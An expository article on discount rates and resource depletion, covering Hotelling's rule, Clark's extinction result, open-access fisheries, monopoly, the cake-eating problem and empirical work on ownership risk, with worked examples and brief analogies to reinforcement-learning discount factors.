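# Discount Rates and Resource Depletion: Hotelling's Rule, Clark's Extinction Result and Impatient AI

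## What is a discount rate, and why treat a mine or a fish stock as an asset?

Natural resource economics studies how fast people use up natural stocks, both those that don't regrow, such as oil and ore, and those that do, such as fish, whales and forests. Much of the subject starts from a choice like the one facing the owner of an oil well, who can sell a barrel today and put the money in a bank, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. If the barrel would bring a profit of 60 dollars today and the bank pays 5 percent a year, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the owner expects a profit of more than 63 dollars. The interest rate therefore affects how long the oil lasts.

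Two results make that link precise. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling showed that in a competitive market the rent on an exhaustible resource (the price of a unit minus the cost of extracting it) rises at the rate of interest. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a sole owner can earn the most by harvesting a species to extinction, if the species grows slowly relative to the discount rate and the last animals still sell for more than they cost to catch. Evidence can show how often real mines, fisheries and whaling fleets have met the conditions for these results, but any claim that the results would carry over to an AI system that discounted the future heavily and managed such stocks is an inference.

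### Present value

The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into that payment if its holder invested it today. The discount rate, written δ, is the yearly rate at which the value of a payoff falls with delay. A payment of A due in t years has a present value of A·e^(−δt), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Here is what 100 dollars due in the future is worth now:

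| Discount rate | Due in 10 years | Due in 50 years | Due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.48 | 60.65 | 36.79 |
| 5% | 60.65 | 8.21 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 36.79 | 0.67 | 0.005 |

With continuous compounding, the present value of a payment depends only on the product of rate and delay, so $100 due in 50 years at 10 percent and $100 due in 100 years at 5 percent are both worth 67 cents today. Present value halves with about every 69 years of delay at 1 percent, and about every seven years at 10 percent. Annual compounding gives slightly different figures. For example, $100 due in ten years at 5 percent is worth $61.39 today instead of $60.65.

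If a stock can yield the same amount every year forever, the sum of those present values is the yearly yield divided by δ. A fishery that makes a profit of 100 dollars a year is then worth 10,000 dollars at 1 percent, 2,000 at 5 percent and 1,000 at 10 percent. At 10 percent, profits after the fiftieth year make up less than 1 percent of that 1,000 dollars, so an owner who discounts at that rate has almost no financial reason to care whether any fish are left by then.

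Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, uses the same idea in the form of a discount factor, γ, which is the weight the system gives to a reward one step later. The equivalent discount rate is δ = −ln γ per step, so the annual rate depends on the length of a step. A discount factor of 0.99 means a rate of about 1 percent a year if a step is a year. If a step is a day, a reward one year away keeps only about 2.6 percent of its value.

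### Three things called a discount rate

Economists use the term "discount rate" for several quantities that have different causes. The first is the market interest rate, which measures what the money from a sale would earn elsewhere. It reflects the owner's opportunities and has little to do with the owner's patience. An oil owner with ample credit who wants cash this year can borrow against the oil instead of pumping it, so even a very impatient owner may do best to time sales according to the market rate.

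Pure time preference, written ρ, is the habit of counting later welfare for less only because it comes later. A market rate can be well above zero even if people have little of it. In the standard model of saving, which *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) sets beside models from biology and machine learning, the return on capital equals ρ plus η times the growth rate of consumption, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, growth at 2 percent and η at 1.5, the return is 4 percent. If ρ were zero, it would still be 3 percent. Most of the rate in this example comes from the expectation that people will be richer in the future, which could prove wrong if the resource in question were important enough.

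The risk of losing the asset also raises the discount rate. Suppose a mine owner faces a 3 percent yearly hazard that a new government will seize the mine. The chance of still owning it after t years is e^(−0.03t). If the interest rate is 5 percent, the owner multiplies this chance by the ordinary discount factor, e^(−0.05t), and so behaves exactly like someone with secure title and a discount rate of 8 percent. Tannira and Bettencourt treat hazards of this kind, which include the agent's own death and the spoiling of the reward, as the most important source of discounting. They concede that mortality alone predicts rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in people and animals, so something else must explain most measured impatience. They also list changes in the measure of value as a cause, as when inflation reduces the worth of a fixed sum.

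An owner may discount future income because the resource could be seized or because they care little about the distant future, and secure title addresses only the first reason. The distinction also matters morally, because a market rate describes what an investor can earn, while discounting the welfare of people born later needs its own justification. Hotelling applied a positive discount rate to the "social value" of a resource as well as to private profit, a choice that Franco, Gaspard and Mueller (2019) call an unsolved ethical question in *Time discounting in Harold Hotelling's approach to natural resource economics*. Economists who advise governments often assume that the social rate is lower than the private one, which Munro and Sumaila (2015) call reasonable in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*.

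### When to wait and when to act

Tannira and Bettencourt give a general rule for when an owner should sell. The owner should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, δ, and act when the two rates become equal. The reward's present value is its size multiplied by the discount factor, so it grows at the reward's growth rate minus δ and peaks when that difference reaches zero.

A payoff that rises from zero by the same amount every year, such as a store that fills at a steady pace, grows by 10 percent in its tenth year, 5 percent in its twentieth and 1 percent in its hundredth. An owner with a discount rate δ of 5 percent therefore collects in year 20. At 10 percent, the owner collects in year 10 and gets half as much. If the payoff's growth rate never changes, the owner either sells at once or waits for ever.

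Most resource owners can also sell their stock a little at a time, and selling a lot at once usually lowers the price per unit. For them, the rule holds at every date in the selling plan. If moving the sale of one barrel from this year to next raises the present value of the whole plan, the plan was not yet the best one, and the owner keeps moving barrels until no such move helps. *Hotelling's Theorem*, a short exposition of the 1931 paper, applies this to oil by treating a deposit as an asset, "just like money in the bank". Owners want to sell when the price is rising more slowly than the interest rate, and to hold when it is rising faster.

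Discounting also applies to costs. An agent who discounts at 5 percent a year will put off forever a loss that grows at 4 percent a year, because each year of delay lowers the loss's present value even though the loss itself grows. Tannira and Bettencourt compare this seemingly rational but ruinous behavior to runaway debt.

We cannot infer an owner's impatience from the speed of extraction alone. Only the gap between the discount rate and the rate at which the owner's reward grows matters, so an owner whose reward grows slowly acts just like one who discounts steeply. A company that empties a mine in ten years may be impatient, or it may expect a substitute to undercut its price, or fear confiscation.

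### Stocks that stay put and stocks that regrow

An owner who leaves a unit of a resource in place gains from any rise in its price and any increase in the number of units. An exhaustible resource, whose size is written S, does not grow, so a barrel of oil left in the ground is still one barrel next year. A renewable resource, whose size is written x, can grow, because uncaught fish may breed.

How much it pays depends on how crowded the stock already is. The usual starting point is logistic growth,

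F(x) = r·x·(1 − x/K),

where F(x) is the yearly addition to the stock, r is the intrinsic growth rate (the proportional growth of a small, uncrowded stock) and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unharvested stock stops growing. Take r = 0.08 and K = 100,000 tonnes. A stock of 10,000 tonnes adds 720 tonnes a year, since there are few fish to breed. A stock of 90,000 tonnes adds 720 as well, since there are many fish and little room or food for more. Growth peaks halfway, at 50,000 tonnes, where the stock adds 2,000 tonnes a year. That peak, rK/4 in general, is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest harvest that a fleet can take every year without shrinking the stock.

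An owner cares about a slightly different number, the annual growth that one more tonne left in the water would add. This is the own rate of return, F′(x) = r·(1 − 2x/K). In the example it is 6.4 percent at 10,000 tonnes, zero at the MSY stock and negative above it, where crowding means an extra tonne reduces growth. It never exceeds r, here 8 percent, however scarce the fish become. So if the price and the cost per tonne are steady, leaving fish in the water can't earn the owner more than 8 percent a year, and a bank may well pay more. Clark's extinction result is based on this limit.

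Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) takes no account of price, cost or the discount rate. The biologist Milner Schaefer developed the theory behind its calculation, and many international fishing agreements of the 1950s adopted it as their goal, according to the history by Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023) in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*. Economists objected early that the largest catch need not be the most valuable use of a fishery, because the last few tonnes may cost more in boats and labour than they bring in.

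### Open access and the sole owner

One of those economists was H. Scott Gordon, a Canadian who came to the problem through fieldwork. In the summer of 1951 he surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, where, as Parent and colleagues recount, lobster landings had stagnated for years while the numbers of traps and fishermen had risen substantially. Gordon argued that the fishermen were many and poor because anyone could join the fishery.

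Suppose each boat in a fishery costs $20,000 a year to run and, when N boats are fishing, lands fish worth 100 − 5N thousand dollars a year. Eight boats land $60,000 each, or $480,000 in total, and make a combined profit of $320,000. A ninth boat would land $55,000 and make a profit of $35,000, so its owner joins. But it raises the total catch by only $15,000, less than it costs to run, because the other boats would otherwise have caught most of what it lands. Newcomers ignore that loss to the others, so boats keep joining until there are sixteen. The total catch is then only $320,000, and nobody makes a profit because each boat lands just enough to cover its costs.

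Economists call this situation, in which anyone may harvest a resource and nobody owns it, open access. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) argued that most of what people meant by overexploitation at sea reflected the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Gordon's model did not include time. Parent and colleagues found in Gordon's and Schaefer's archives that, contrary to what textbooks often claim, Gordon did not use Schaefer's growth equation. Schaefer himself combined it with Gordon's economics in 1957.

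Some twenty years after Gordon's article, S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop objected that economists had come to use his term "common property" to mean a free-for-all, even though communities had managed shared resources well since prehistory. Karpoff (2021) makes a related complaint about Garrett Hardin's famous 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, which attributed the problem to free will in a crowded world. Gordon and others had already attributed it to rights of use that exclude nobody. On either account, the damage occurs because users cannot keep others out, so a village that limits its own catch does not count as open access.

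Gordon thought that a sole owner with full control could achieve the best outcome for society. A year later Anthony Scott showed that this depends on how far ahead the owner looks. A former student summarises his argument in *Tribute to Anthony Scott* (2005), published by the North American Association of Fisheries Economists (NAAFE): an owner who cares only about the current season gets the same result as open access. Such an owner has, in effect, an infinite discount rate. Scott also wrote that natural resources are a region's capital and that conserving them is investment, just as adding machines is.

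Scott's rule, as Munro and Sumaila restate it, is that an owner with a positive but finite discount rate should build up the stock until the rent from catching one more fish today equals the present value of the future rents lost by catching it. Suppose that landing an extra tonne now earns a profit of 600 dollars but reduces profits by 40 dollars in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the lost profits are worth 800 dollars today, so the owner leaves the tonne in the sea. At 10 percent, they are worth 400 dollars, so the owner catches it.

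## How fast does the owner of a finite stock use it up?

Ore doesn't regrow, so a mine owner gains from waiting only if the price rises. In *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931), Hotelling applied this reasoning to the whole life of a mine. He assumed that owners know how much ore they have, that they want to maximize the present value of their profits, and that the interest rate is constant.

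Hotelling came to the subject through accounting. Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha (2022), in *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources*, went through his unpublished papers and found that he took up mines in November 1924, after a month spent mostly on a theory of how machines lose value. The published article opens with the conservation movement, but his drafts of the introduction still did not mention the movement in December 1929. He saw a mine as another asset to value, with contents that nobody could replace.

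### Why the rent rises at the rate of interest

Suppose that many small owners hold the ore, so that none of them can move the price alone. Write p for the rent on a unit of ore. A unit sold today earns p₀, and a unit sold t years from now has a present value of p(t)·e^(−δt). If the later sale is worth more, owners hold ore back, which makes ore scarcer today and pushes today's price up. If today's sale is worth more, owners rush to sell and push today's price down. Ore reaches the market at both dates only when owners have no reason to prefer one to the other, which requires

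p(t) = p₀·e^(δt).

Under Hotelling's rule, at an interest rate of 5 percent, a rent of 20 dollars has to become about 21 dollars next year and 33 dollars in ten years. Hotelling's article drew little attention for decades. Robert Solow named the rule in 1974 (Gaspard and Missemer, 2022, *Optimalité, équité et prix du carbone*), and it has been a standard tool of resource economics ever since.

The market price rises more slowly than the rent when extraction costs money. If ore sells for 60 dollars and costs 40 dollars to dig up, the rent is 20 dollars, and a 5 percent rise in the rent adds one dollar to the price, or 1.7 percent. Tannira and Bettencourt write the rule in this form, with the yearly rise in price divided by the price minus the extraction cost. If the cost stays at 40 dollars, the rent makes up a growing share of the price, and after fifty years the price is rising 4.3 percent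 a year.

Owners may discount at different rates. Hotelling noted that differences in their "degrees of impatience" affect the order in which they extract, just as differences in cost do. When rents rise at 5 percent, an owner who discounts at 8 percent sells as fast as possible, while one who discounts at 3 percent leaves the ore in the ground. An impatient small owner therefore empties their mine early, but this hardly changes how long the world's supply lasts.

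### How demand and supply set the price and the date of exhaustion

Hotelling's rule determines how quickly the rent rises, and two more conditions determine where it starts. Total sales over the life of the mine must equal the stock, S, and the price must reach the most anyone will pay just as the last unit is sold. If the ore ran out before the price reached that level, the price would jump, and an owner who had kept a unit back would make a large gain. If the price reached that level with ore still in the ground, nobody would buy the remainder, so its owners would have done better to sell it sooner for less.

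Hotelling worked through a case in which buyers take 5 − p units a year. Nobody pays more than 5 for a unit, and buyers take no more than five units a year even at a price of zero. Write T for the date of exhaustion. The price starts at p₀ and reaches 5 at date T, so p₀ = 5·e^(−δT). Adding up sales from the start until T and setting the total equal to S gives

e^(−δT) = 1 + δ(S/5 − T).

Exactly one positive value of T solves this equation. Hotelling left the size of the stock open, but with a stock of 100 units it gives these results:

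| Interest rate | Starting price | Use at the start (units a year) | Years until exhaustion | Value of the deposit today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.47 | 2.53 | 70.7 | 247 |
| 2% | 1.75 | 3.25 | 52.5 | 175 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 4.21 | 36.8 | 79 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 4.74 | 29.5 | 26 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 4.97 | 25.0 | 3 |

The last column follows from the rule. Every unit has the same present value whenever its owner sells it, so the deposit is worth 100 times the starting price. At an interest rate of 10 percent instead of 2 percent, it is worth 85 percent less. The speed of extraction changes much less, since initial use rises by a little under half and the deposit runs out 23 years earlier. After twenty years, 43 units remain at 2 percent and 17 at 10 percent.

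The stock lasts at least twenty years however high the interest rate is, because buyers never take more than five units a year, even if the owner wants to sell faster. At high rates δ, the mine lasts very close to 20 + 1/δ years, or about 21 years at 100 percent a year.

An owner with a larger stock also sells more each year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, doubling the deposit from 100 to 200 units lowers the starting price from 0.79 to 0.26, so buyers use more. The deposit then lasts 59 years instead of 37, an increase of only 60 percent.

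The shape of demand determines whether the stock ever runs out. If buyers will still take a tiny amount at any price, however high, extraction continues forever at a shrinking rate. More generally, Hotelling wrote that the higher the price owners expect when output becomes very small, compared with the price at rapid output, the longer the mine operates.

To follow the rule, owners have to know the total stock, the interest rate and demand decades ahead. Missemer and colleagues stress that Hotelling stated it for an idealized asset whose only special feature is a known, finite amount, and that he added further principles when he turned to real minerals, with their uneven locations and rising costs. Later economists have often applied the rule without these additions to oil and metals, where *The Hotelling Rule in Non-Renewable Resource Economics* (Ferreira da Cunha and Missemer, 2020) acknowledges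 that it has empirical shortfalls. A higher interest rate can even slow extraction, because it makes mining equipment more expensive to finance.

### Competition and the social optimum

A higher interest rate gives private owners a reason to extract faster. Hotelling proved that, under ideal conditions, their schedule is also the best one for the public, provided that the public discounts at the same rate. He defined the social value of a year's output as the most that buyers would pay for it, unit by unit, which is the area under the demand curve. He then looked for the schedule with the largest total discounted value.

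The argument is similar to the one for a single owner, except that the planner counts what each unit is worth to its buyer instead of profit. The planner moves units between dates until the last unit sold at each date has the same present value, so the price must rise at rate δ. Because competitive owners produce the same path, a benevolent planner would also exhaust the stock in 36.8 years in the example above with an interest rate of 5 percent.

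Hotelling warned that this does not justify leaving mines unregulated. The proof assumes that everyone knows where the ore is and who owns it. In the oil fields of his day, each discovery set off a rush, with landowners drilling along their property lines to get the oil before their neighbours did. They put up large numbers of derricks at 50,000 dollars or more each, and much oil and gas went to waste for lack of storage. Like fishermen in an open-access fishery, they had little reason to leave any for later, because their neighbours would soon pump out whatever they left.

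### Monopoly

Conservationists in 1931 complained that minerals were too cheap and that the present generation was using them up too fast. Hotelling pointed out that monopoly tends to slow extraction. A monopolist who sells one more unit lowers the price of all the other units sold that year, so the monopolist decides how much to sell based on marginal revenue, the extra income after subtracting that loss. The monopolist's best plan makes marginal revenue rise at rate δ, whereas under competition the rent itself rises at that rate.

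When buyers take 5 − p units a year, a sale of q units brings in q(5 − q), and marginal revenue is 5 − 2q. Each year the monopolist sells half of what competitive owners would sell from a stock twice as large. At a 5 percent interest rate, the monopolist starts by selling 2.37 units a year at a price of 2.63, whereas competitive owners would start with 4.21 units at 0.79. The stock lasts 59 years under the monopolist and 37 under competition. A higher interest rate shortens the monopolist's schedule, to 50 years at 10 percent, but never below 40, because selling more than 2.5 units a year would reduce the monopolist's income.

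That floor comes from this demand curve. Hotelling also solved a monopoly case in which buyers will absorb any quantity at a low enough price. In that case, the stock runs out after the square root of 2KS/δ years, where K is the highest price anyone will pay. With K equal to 1 and a stock of 100, it lasts 100 years at 2 percent and 50 years at 8 percent. Quadrupling the interest rate halves the life of the mine, which approaches zero as the rate keeps rising.

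The slowdown under monopoly depends on demand too. If sales always fall by 2 percent when the price rises by 1 percent, marginal revenue is half the price at every level of output, so when marginal revenue rises at rate δ, the price does too. If extraction also costs nothing, the monopolist sells the same amount as competing owners would. Monopoly slows extraction in Hotelling's first example because buyers there become more sensitive to price as it goes up, which gives a monopolist a reason to start with a high price and raise it slowly.

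Hotelling therefore warned that anyone who tries to save minerals by forbidding production may be helping those who want high prices for their own profit. He preferred taxes to bans. The American government was then withdrawing oil land from use while taking steps to prosecute Californian oil companies for keeping prices up. Hotelling defended both policies, arguing that waste and monopoly were separate evils.

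### A planner who uses the stock directly

A planner who uses the stock instead of selling it faces no demand curve, so the speed of depletion depends on how the planner values use. Suppose the utility of using q units a year has constant curvature η, as in the standard model of saving. One more unit then adds utility of q^(−η). If η is 1, doubling annual use halves the value of an extra unit.

The best plan again leaves nothing to gain from moving a unit between dates, so q^(−η)·e^(−δt) must stay constant. This holds only if use falls at the rate δ/η every year. A flow that starts at q₀ and shrinks at that rate forever adds up to q₀ divided by δ/η. Setting this total equal to the stock gives

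q₀ = (δ/η)·S.

The same calculation applies to the remaining stock at every later date, so the planner always uses a share δ/η of it per year. With η = 1, half the stock is gone after about 35 years at 2 percent and after 3.5 years at 20 percent. After a century, the planner has 13.5 percent of the original stock left at 2 percent and about two billionths at 20 percent.

The discount rate has much more effect here than in the market example. A planner with ten times the discount rate uses the stock ten times as fast, because demand does not limit use. Higher curvature slows depletion. At a 20 percent discount rate, a planner with η = 2 would take seven years instead of 3.5 to use half the stock, since using a lot in a short time brings less satisfaction per unit.

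At the other extreme, utility is linear and η is zero, so the thousandth unit used today is worth as much as the first. A unit kept until next year is then worth less than the same unit today, and the best plan is to use the whole stock at once. Tannira and Bettencourt describe the general case, in which an agent with linear payoffs does best to cash in every unit at the same moment, and only diminishing returns give it a reason to spread them out. If the planner's equipment can process only five units a year, the planner runs it at full capacity and a stock of 100 lasts twenty years at any positive discount rate, whether 1 percent or 50 percent.

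The formula carries over to an agent that acts in steps and uses a discount factor, γ. With one user, the equations in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2015) imply that the user takes a share 1 − γ^(1/η) of the remaining stock at each step. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.5, that is about 2 percent per step, and half the stock is gone after 34 or 35 steps. This takes about a generation if a step is a year, or five weeks if a step is a day.

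### The cake-eating problem

As δ falls towards zero, so does δ/η, the share of the stock the planner uses each year. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, with η = 1, the planner takes almost 700 years to use half the stock. If the discount rate is exactly zero, however, the planner has no best plan.

Economists call this the cake-eating problem, because the stock is like a cake that never grows. If a plan uses more in one year than in another, evening out the two years raises total undiscounted utility, because an extra unit is worth more in the year with less use. A best plan would therefore have to use the same amount every year forever. No such plan exists, because using any constant amount above zero eventually exhausts the stock, and using nothing gives the planner no benefit.

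Suppose each year's utility is the square root of the amount used. Spreading 100 units over 100 years gives a total utility of 100, over 400 years gives 200, and over 10,000 years gives 1,000. Spreading the stock over more years always raises the total, so no plan is best, and the limit of these plans is the worst one, in which nobody ever uses anything. If there is a fixed last year, the best plan is to divide the stock equally among the remaining years.

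A second user also removes it, but the stock is used up much faster. Mitra and Sorger studied a game in which several identical players draw on one finite stock and each takes a constant share of what remains. By their equations, two players with no discounting and η = 0.4 each take 28 percent of the remaining stock every period, or 56 percent together. A sole owner would use 56 percent per period only with a discount factor of 0.72. Each player knows that the other will take 28 percent of anything left behind, which has the same effect on the decision as impatience.

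Their result holds only under some restrictions. Without discounting, two players settle on positive shares of this kind only if η is below one half, and Mitra and Sorger note that a continuous-time version has quite different requirements. They also show that, with discounting, the players' combined share rises with the number of players and with their impatience.

### Should a planner discount at all?

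Hotelling used a positive discount rate even when judging the public interest, and he gave three replies to the objection that "future pleasures are ethically equivalent to present pleasure of the same intensity". Capital is productive, so goods available now can grow into more goods later. Future pleasures become less certain the further off they are. Finally, his measure of social value counted goods rather than happiness, which depends on who receives the goods. He wrote that platinum does more good in electrical and chemical work than in jewellery, but he left such questions to income and inheritance taxes.

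The reply about capital is the most substantial. If a mine's profits go into factories that earn 5 percent, people in fifty years may be better off with the factories than with the ore. This requires that somebody invest the profits and that factories can substitute for the ore. Hotelling took the interest rate as given because no single mine has much effect on it. He added that interest rates would be very high if all the earth's resources were close to exhaustion and humanity had sunk into poverty. The choices of a planner in charge of everything would therefore partly determine the interest rate, so the rate could not justify those choices.

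Uncertainty supports a discount rate only as high as the yearly chance that the future benefit never arrives. Even if the reply about goods and happiness is right, a schedule that maximizes the value of goods may still treat later generations badly.

Three years before Hotelling's article, the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey had held that discounting later welfare unjustifiably favors people alive now. Hotelling cited Ramsey's work on saving with admiration, but according to *An Inquiry into the Ramsey-Hotelling Connection*, which draws on archival material, the two had little personal or theoretical connection. Later critics concluded that Hotelling had disregarded ethics. Franco and colleagues, who read his papers, disagree. They argue that he thought of what he was discounting as a concrete benefit, which is compatible with Ramsey's view, and that he expected fairness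 between generations to be handled politically, through taxes that correct the interest rate.

That defence shows that Hotelling was not indifferent, but it does not say how to choose a discount rate. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) review the two main ways of choosing one for public projects, using market prices or ethical principles, and conclude that the market approach is not entirely persuasive even if markets are perfect.

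The choice of discount rate matters a great deal in climate policy, where economists now treat the carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit as an exhaustible stock whose price rises by Hotelling's rule. If the price has to reach 500 euros a tonne in thirty years, it would start at about 274 euros with a rate of 2 percent and at about 130 euros with the 4.5 percent that a French government commission adopted. Gaspard and Missemer note that a high rate postpones the effort and risks a price rise so steep that governments abandon the plan and exceed the emissions limit. They also object to presenting the rule as ethically neutral, and say Hotelling never believed it was.

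In a 1986 passage quoted in the online notes *Discounting*, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that an individual is right to discount because anyone may die on any day. A nation, and especially mankind, behaves as if it were immortal, so he thought it should value future welfare without discounting. On this view, Hotelling was correct about the mine owner, but it is a mistake to apply the owner's discounting to a nation or mankind.

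An immortal society that doesn't discount, however, faces the cake-eating problem when its stock is finite, because it can always do better by waiting longer. It needs either some way to replace the resource or some reason to think that its future might end, and even a small chance of that is enough. If humanity faced a 0.1 percent risk of extinction every year and had no pure time preference, its discount rate would be 0.1 percent, and with η = 1 it would use a thousandth of the remaining stock each year.

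## Does a higher discount rate always mean faster extraction?

In Hotelling's model, a higher interest rate empties the mine sooner, and a planner who discounts steeply uses up a stock faster than a patient one. Neither result holds for every owner. An impatient owner who can borrow may extract at the same pace as a patient one, and a higher interest rate can slow extraction by making mining equipment more expensive. Economists have found less oil drilling but more forest clearing in countries where property is insecure.

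### An impatient owner who can borrow

Dasgupta, Eastwood and Heal (1978), in *Resource Management in a Trading Economy*, studied a country that owns a finite stock of a resource such as oil. The country can use the oil in its own factories or export it, and it can invest the proceeds at home or abroad. If foreign investments pay a fixed return that the country is too small to affect, the best speed of extraction doesn't depend on the country's discount rate, δ, or the curvature of its utility, η. The country does best to maximize its wealth by moving it between oil, factories and foreign investments until all three earn the same return. Its discount rate affects only when it spends the money.

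Suppose a country has 100 million barrels of oil that cost nothing to extract, and it exports all of them. Its buyers cut their purchases by 2 percent whenever the price rises by 1 percent, and the market interest rate is 5 percent. In the most profitable plan, the price rises by 5 percent a year, so exports fall by 10 percent a year and the country sells about a tenth of its remaining oil each year. At a starting price of $60, it earns about $600 million in the first year, and the whole deposit is worth $6 billion.

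A patient government with a δ of 1 percent and an impatient one with a δ of 20 percent pump the same amount of oil at every date, but they spend at different rates. With η = 1, each does best to spend a share δ of the country's wealth each year. The patient government spends $60 million in the first year and saves the rest of its oil income. The impatient one spends $1.2 billion, half of it borrowed, and its debt peaks at $2.3 billion after eleven years. In year 30 the oil still brings in $134 million, but about $121 million of that goes to lenders.

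If neither government could save or borrow, each could spend only what it earned from oil that year. The patient one would pump 1 percent of its remaining oil a year and the impatient one 20 percent. If they could save and borrow, the same difference in impatience would not affect how fast they pump.

Lenders also have to trust the borrower. By year 30 the impatient government owes 95 percent of what its remaining oil is worth and would gain a lot by defaulting. Lenders who foresee this will stop lending much earlier, unless they have a secure claim on the oil. Once a government reaches its credit limit, it can bring spending forward only by pumping faster.

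The result also depends on the country being small. Dasgupta and colleagues showed that if the return on foreign investment falls as the country invests more, the speed of extraction again depends on the country's preferences. The same is generally true if a new technology might suddenly reduce demand for the oil at an unknown date, because the country's preferences affect how it allows for that risk. They thought the simple case was perhaps not a bad approximation to the real world. It cannot describe the world as a whole, which has no outside lender. They noted that in models without trade, the best speed of depletion is very sensitive to the discount rate.

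### When a higher rate makes extraction more expensive

Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, argued that economists were wrong to assume that a higher discount rate always means faster depletion. Mining requires equipment, and the interest rate is part of the cost of that equipment. Stollery (1990), in *The discount rate and resource extraction*, described two opposing effects. A higher rate lowers the value of ore left in the ground, which encourages extraction, but raises the cost of the capital needed to extract it. He used simulations of the copper and bituminous coal industries to compare the size of the two effects.

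We can add equipment to Hotelling's example, in which buyers take 5 − p units a year at price p from a stock of 100. Suppose that extracting one unit a year takes a machine worth 10, which never wears out and can be hired by resource owners. The yearly hire charge is then 10 times the interest rate, or 0.50 at 5 percent.

| Interest rate | Hire cost per unit | Years until exhaustion, no equipment needed | Years until exhaustion, equipment needed | Use at the start, equipment needed |
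|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 3.16 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 36.8 | 39.4 | 3.87 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 29.5 | 34.7 | 3.88 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 3.00 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 23.3 | 53.3 | 2.00 |

When mining needs equipment, the stock runs out soonest at an interest rate of about 12 percent. Above that, the higher charge for hiring equipment raises the price of ore and buyers take less, so a mine at 30 percent lasts about as long as one at 2 percent. At 50 percent, the hire charge alone equals the most that anyone will pay, so the ore stays in the ground.

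A substitute that takes heavy investment to produce can have a similar effect. Suppose extraction is free, but buyers switch to a substitute, such as synthetic fuel, once the resource costs as much. If the substitute always costs 2 a unit, raising the interest rate from 2 to 20 percent shortens the life of the stock from 28.8 years to 22.0. Suppose instead that producing one unit of the substitute a year requires a plant worth 20. Each unit then costs the interest on the plant, which is 0.40 at 2 percent and 4 at 20 percent. The stock lasts 21.4 years at 2 percent and 24.0 at 20 percent, because a more expensive substitute lets the price of the resource rise further before buyers switch.

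These examples assume that the rate for equipment rises along with the rate for ore. That happens when the market interest rate rises, or when an owner without access to credit has to buy machines with their own money. An owner who is personally impatient but can hire machines at the market rate has no such reason to slow down, and neither does an owner whose machines are already in place and have no other use. A higher rate makes the second owner extract faster at first, and extraction slows later, when the machines wear out and nobody replaces them.

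### Insecure ownership, oil and forests

The risk of confiscation acts like a higher discount rate, so economists can study the effects of high rates without measuring anyone's patience. They can compare countries with secure and insecure ownership.

In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (1997, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000), Bohn and Deacon began by estimating how politics affects investment in general. They used 3,225 observations, each covering one country in one year, and controlled for income, schooling and trade. Parliamentary democracies invested the most and monarchies the least. The gap was 8.5 percent of national output, about half the average investment rate. A one-percentage-point increase in the yearly probability of a revolution went with a fall of 0.14 percentage points in the share of output invested. Bohn and Deacon combined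 these political effects into an index of how secure ownership was in each country, then tested whether the index could explain the use of oil and forests.

For oil, they had to allow for geology, since companies drill more where there is more to find. They estimated each country's oil abundance from the share of its wells that struck oil, using data on 30 countries from 1957 to 1988. With abundance, the oil price and several other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in the security index was associated with a 46 percent change in the number of wells drilled. The estimated effect of security fell by about a third when they allowed for differences between continents, but it remained statistically significant.

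Oil production from known reserves also tended to be slower in riskier countries. Bohn and Deacon's model allows the risk of confiscation to either speed up or slow down extraction. Companies that fear confiscation want to sell their oil before they lose it, but they also avoid buying pumps and pipelines that a government could seize. Bohn and Deacon concluded that the lack of investment apparently matters more for oil, because extracting it takes so much capital. Clearing a forest for fuel or farmland takes mostly labour, and riskier countries tended to lose more forest cover. Their results suggest that making property more secure would protect forests but speed up oil drilling, which they called a mixed blessing for anyone worried about carbon emissions.

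The index is an indirect measure. In the investment estimates, for example, countries with more political purges invested more, which Bohn and Deacon attribute to an unmeasured difference between Latin American and African countries. The drilling estimates also leave out income. A poor country with little capital would probably drill fewer wells and clear more forest even if its property rights were secure, so poverty might explain part of the contrast.

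Other researchers have tried to explain the mixed evidence with models of rivalry. *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources* (Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini, 2012) studies firms that share a stock and know that a government may expel some of them, but not which ones. Each firm has a reason to extract quickly, since it may be expelled, but also a reason to wait, since it will have fewer rivals if it stays.

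### Discount rates that fall with delay

In the examples so far, δ stays constant, but many economists think governments should discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future. Martin Weitzman surveyed more than two thousand economists, and their answers supported a rate of 4 percent for the first five years, falling in stages to 1 percent after 75 years and to zero after 300.

Dugan and Trimborn (2020), in *The Optimal Extraction of Non-Renewable Resources under Hyperbolic Discounting*, worked out what a falling rate does to a finite stock. They used the rate

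δ(t) = ab/(1 + at),

which starts at ab and shrinks towards zero. To keep the comparison fair, they chose a constant rate that gives the same present value to a steady stream of benefits. With a = 0.02 and b = 2, the falling rate starts at 4 percent and the matching constant rate is 2 percent. If η = 1, a planner who follows each rate has this much of the stock left:

| Year | Falling rate at that date | Stock left, falling rate | Stock left, constant 2% |
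|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 50% | 37% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 33% | 14% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 20% | 2% |

Both planners start by using 2 percent of the stock a year, even though one discounts the coming year at 4 percent. That planner expects to be more patient later, so saves some of the stock for then. Dugan and Trimborn proved that, when η is 1 or more, the falling rate always leaves a larger stock.

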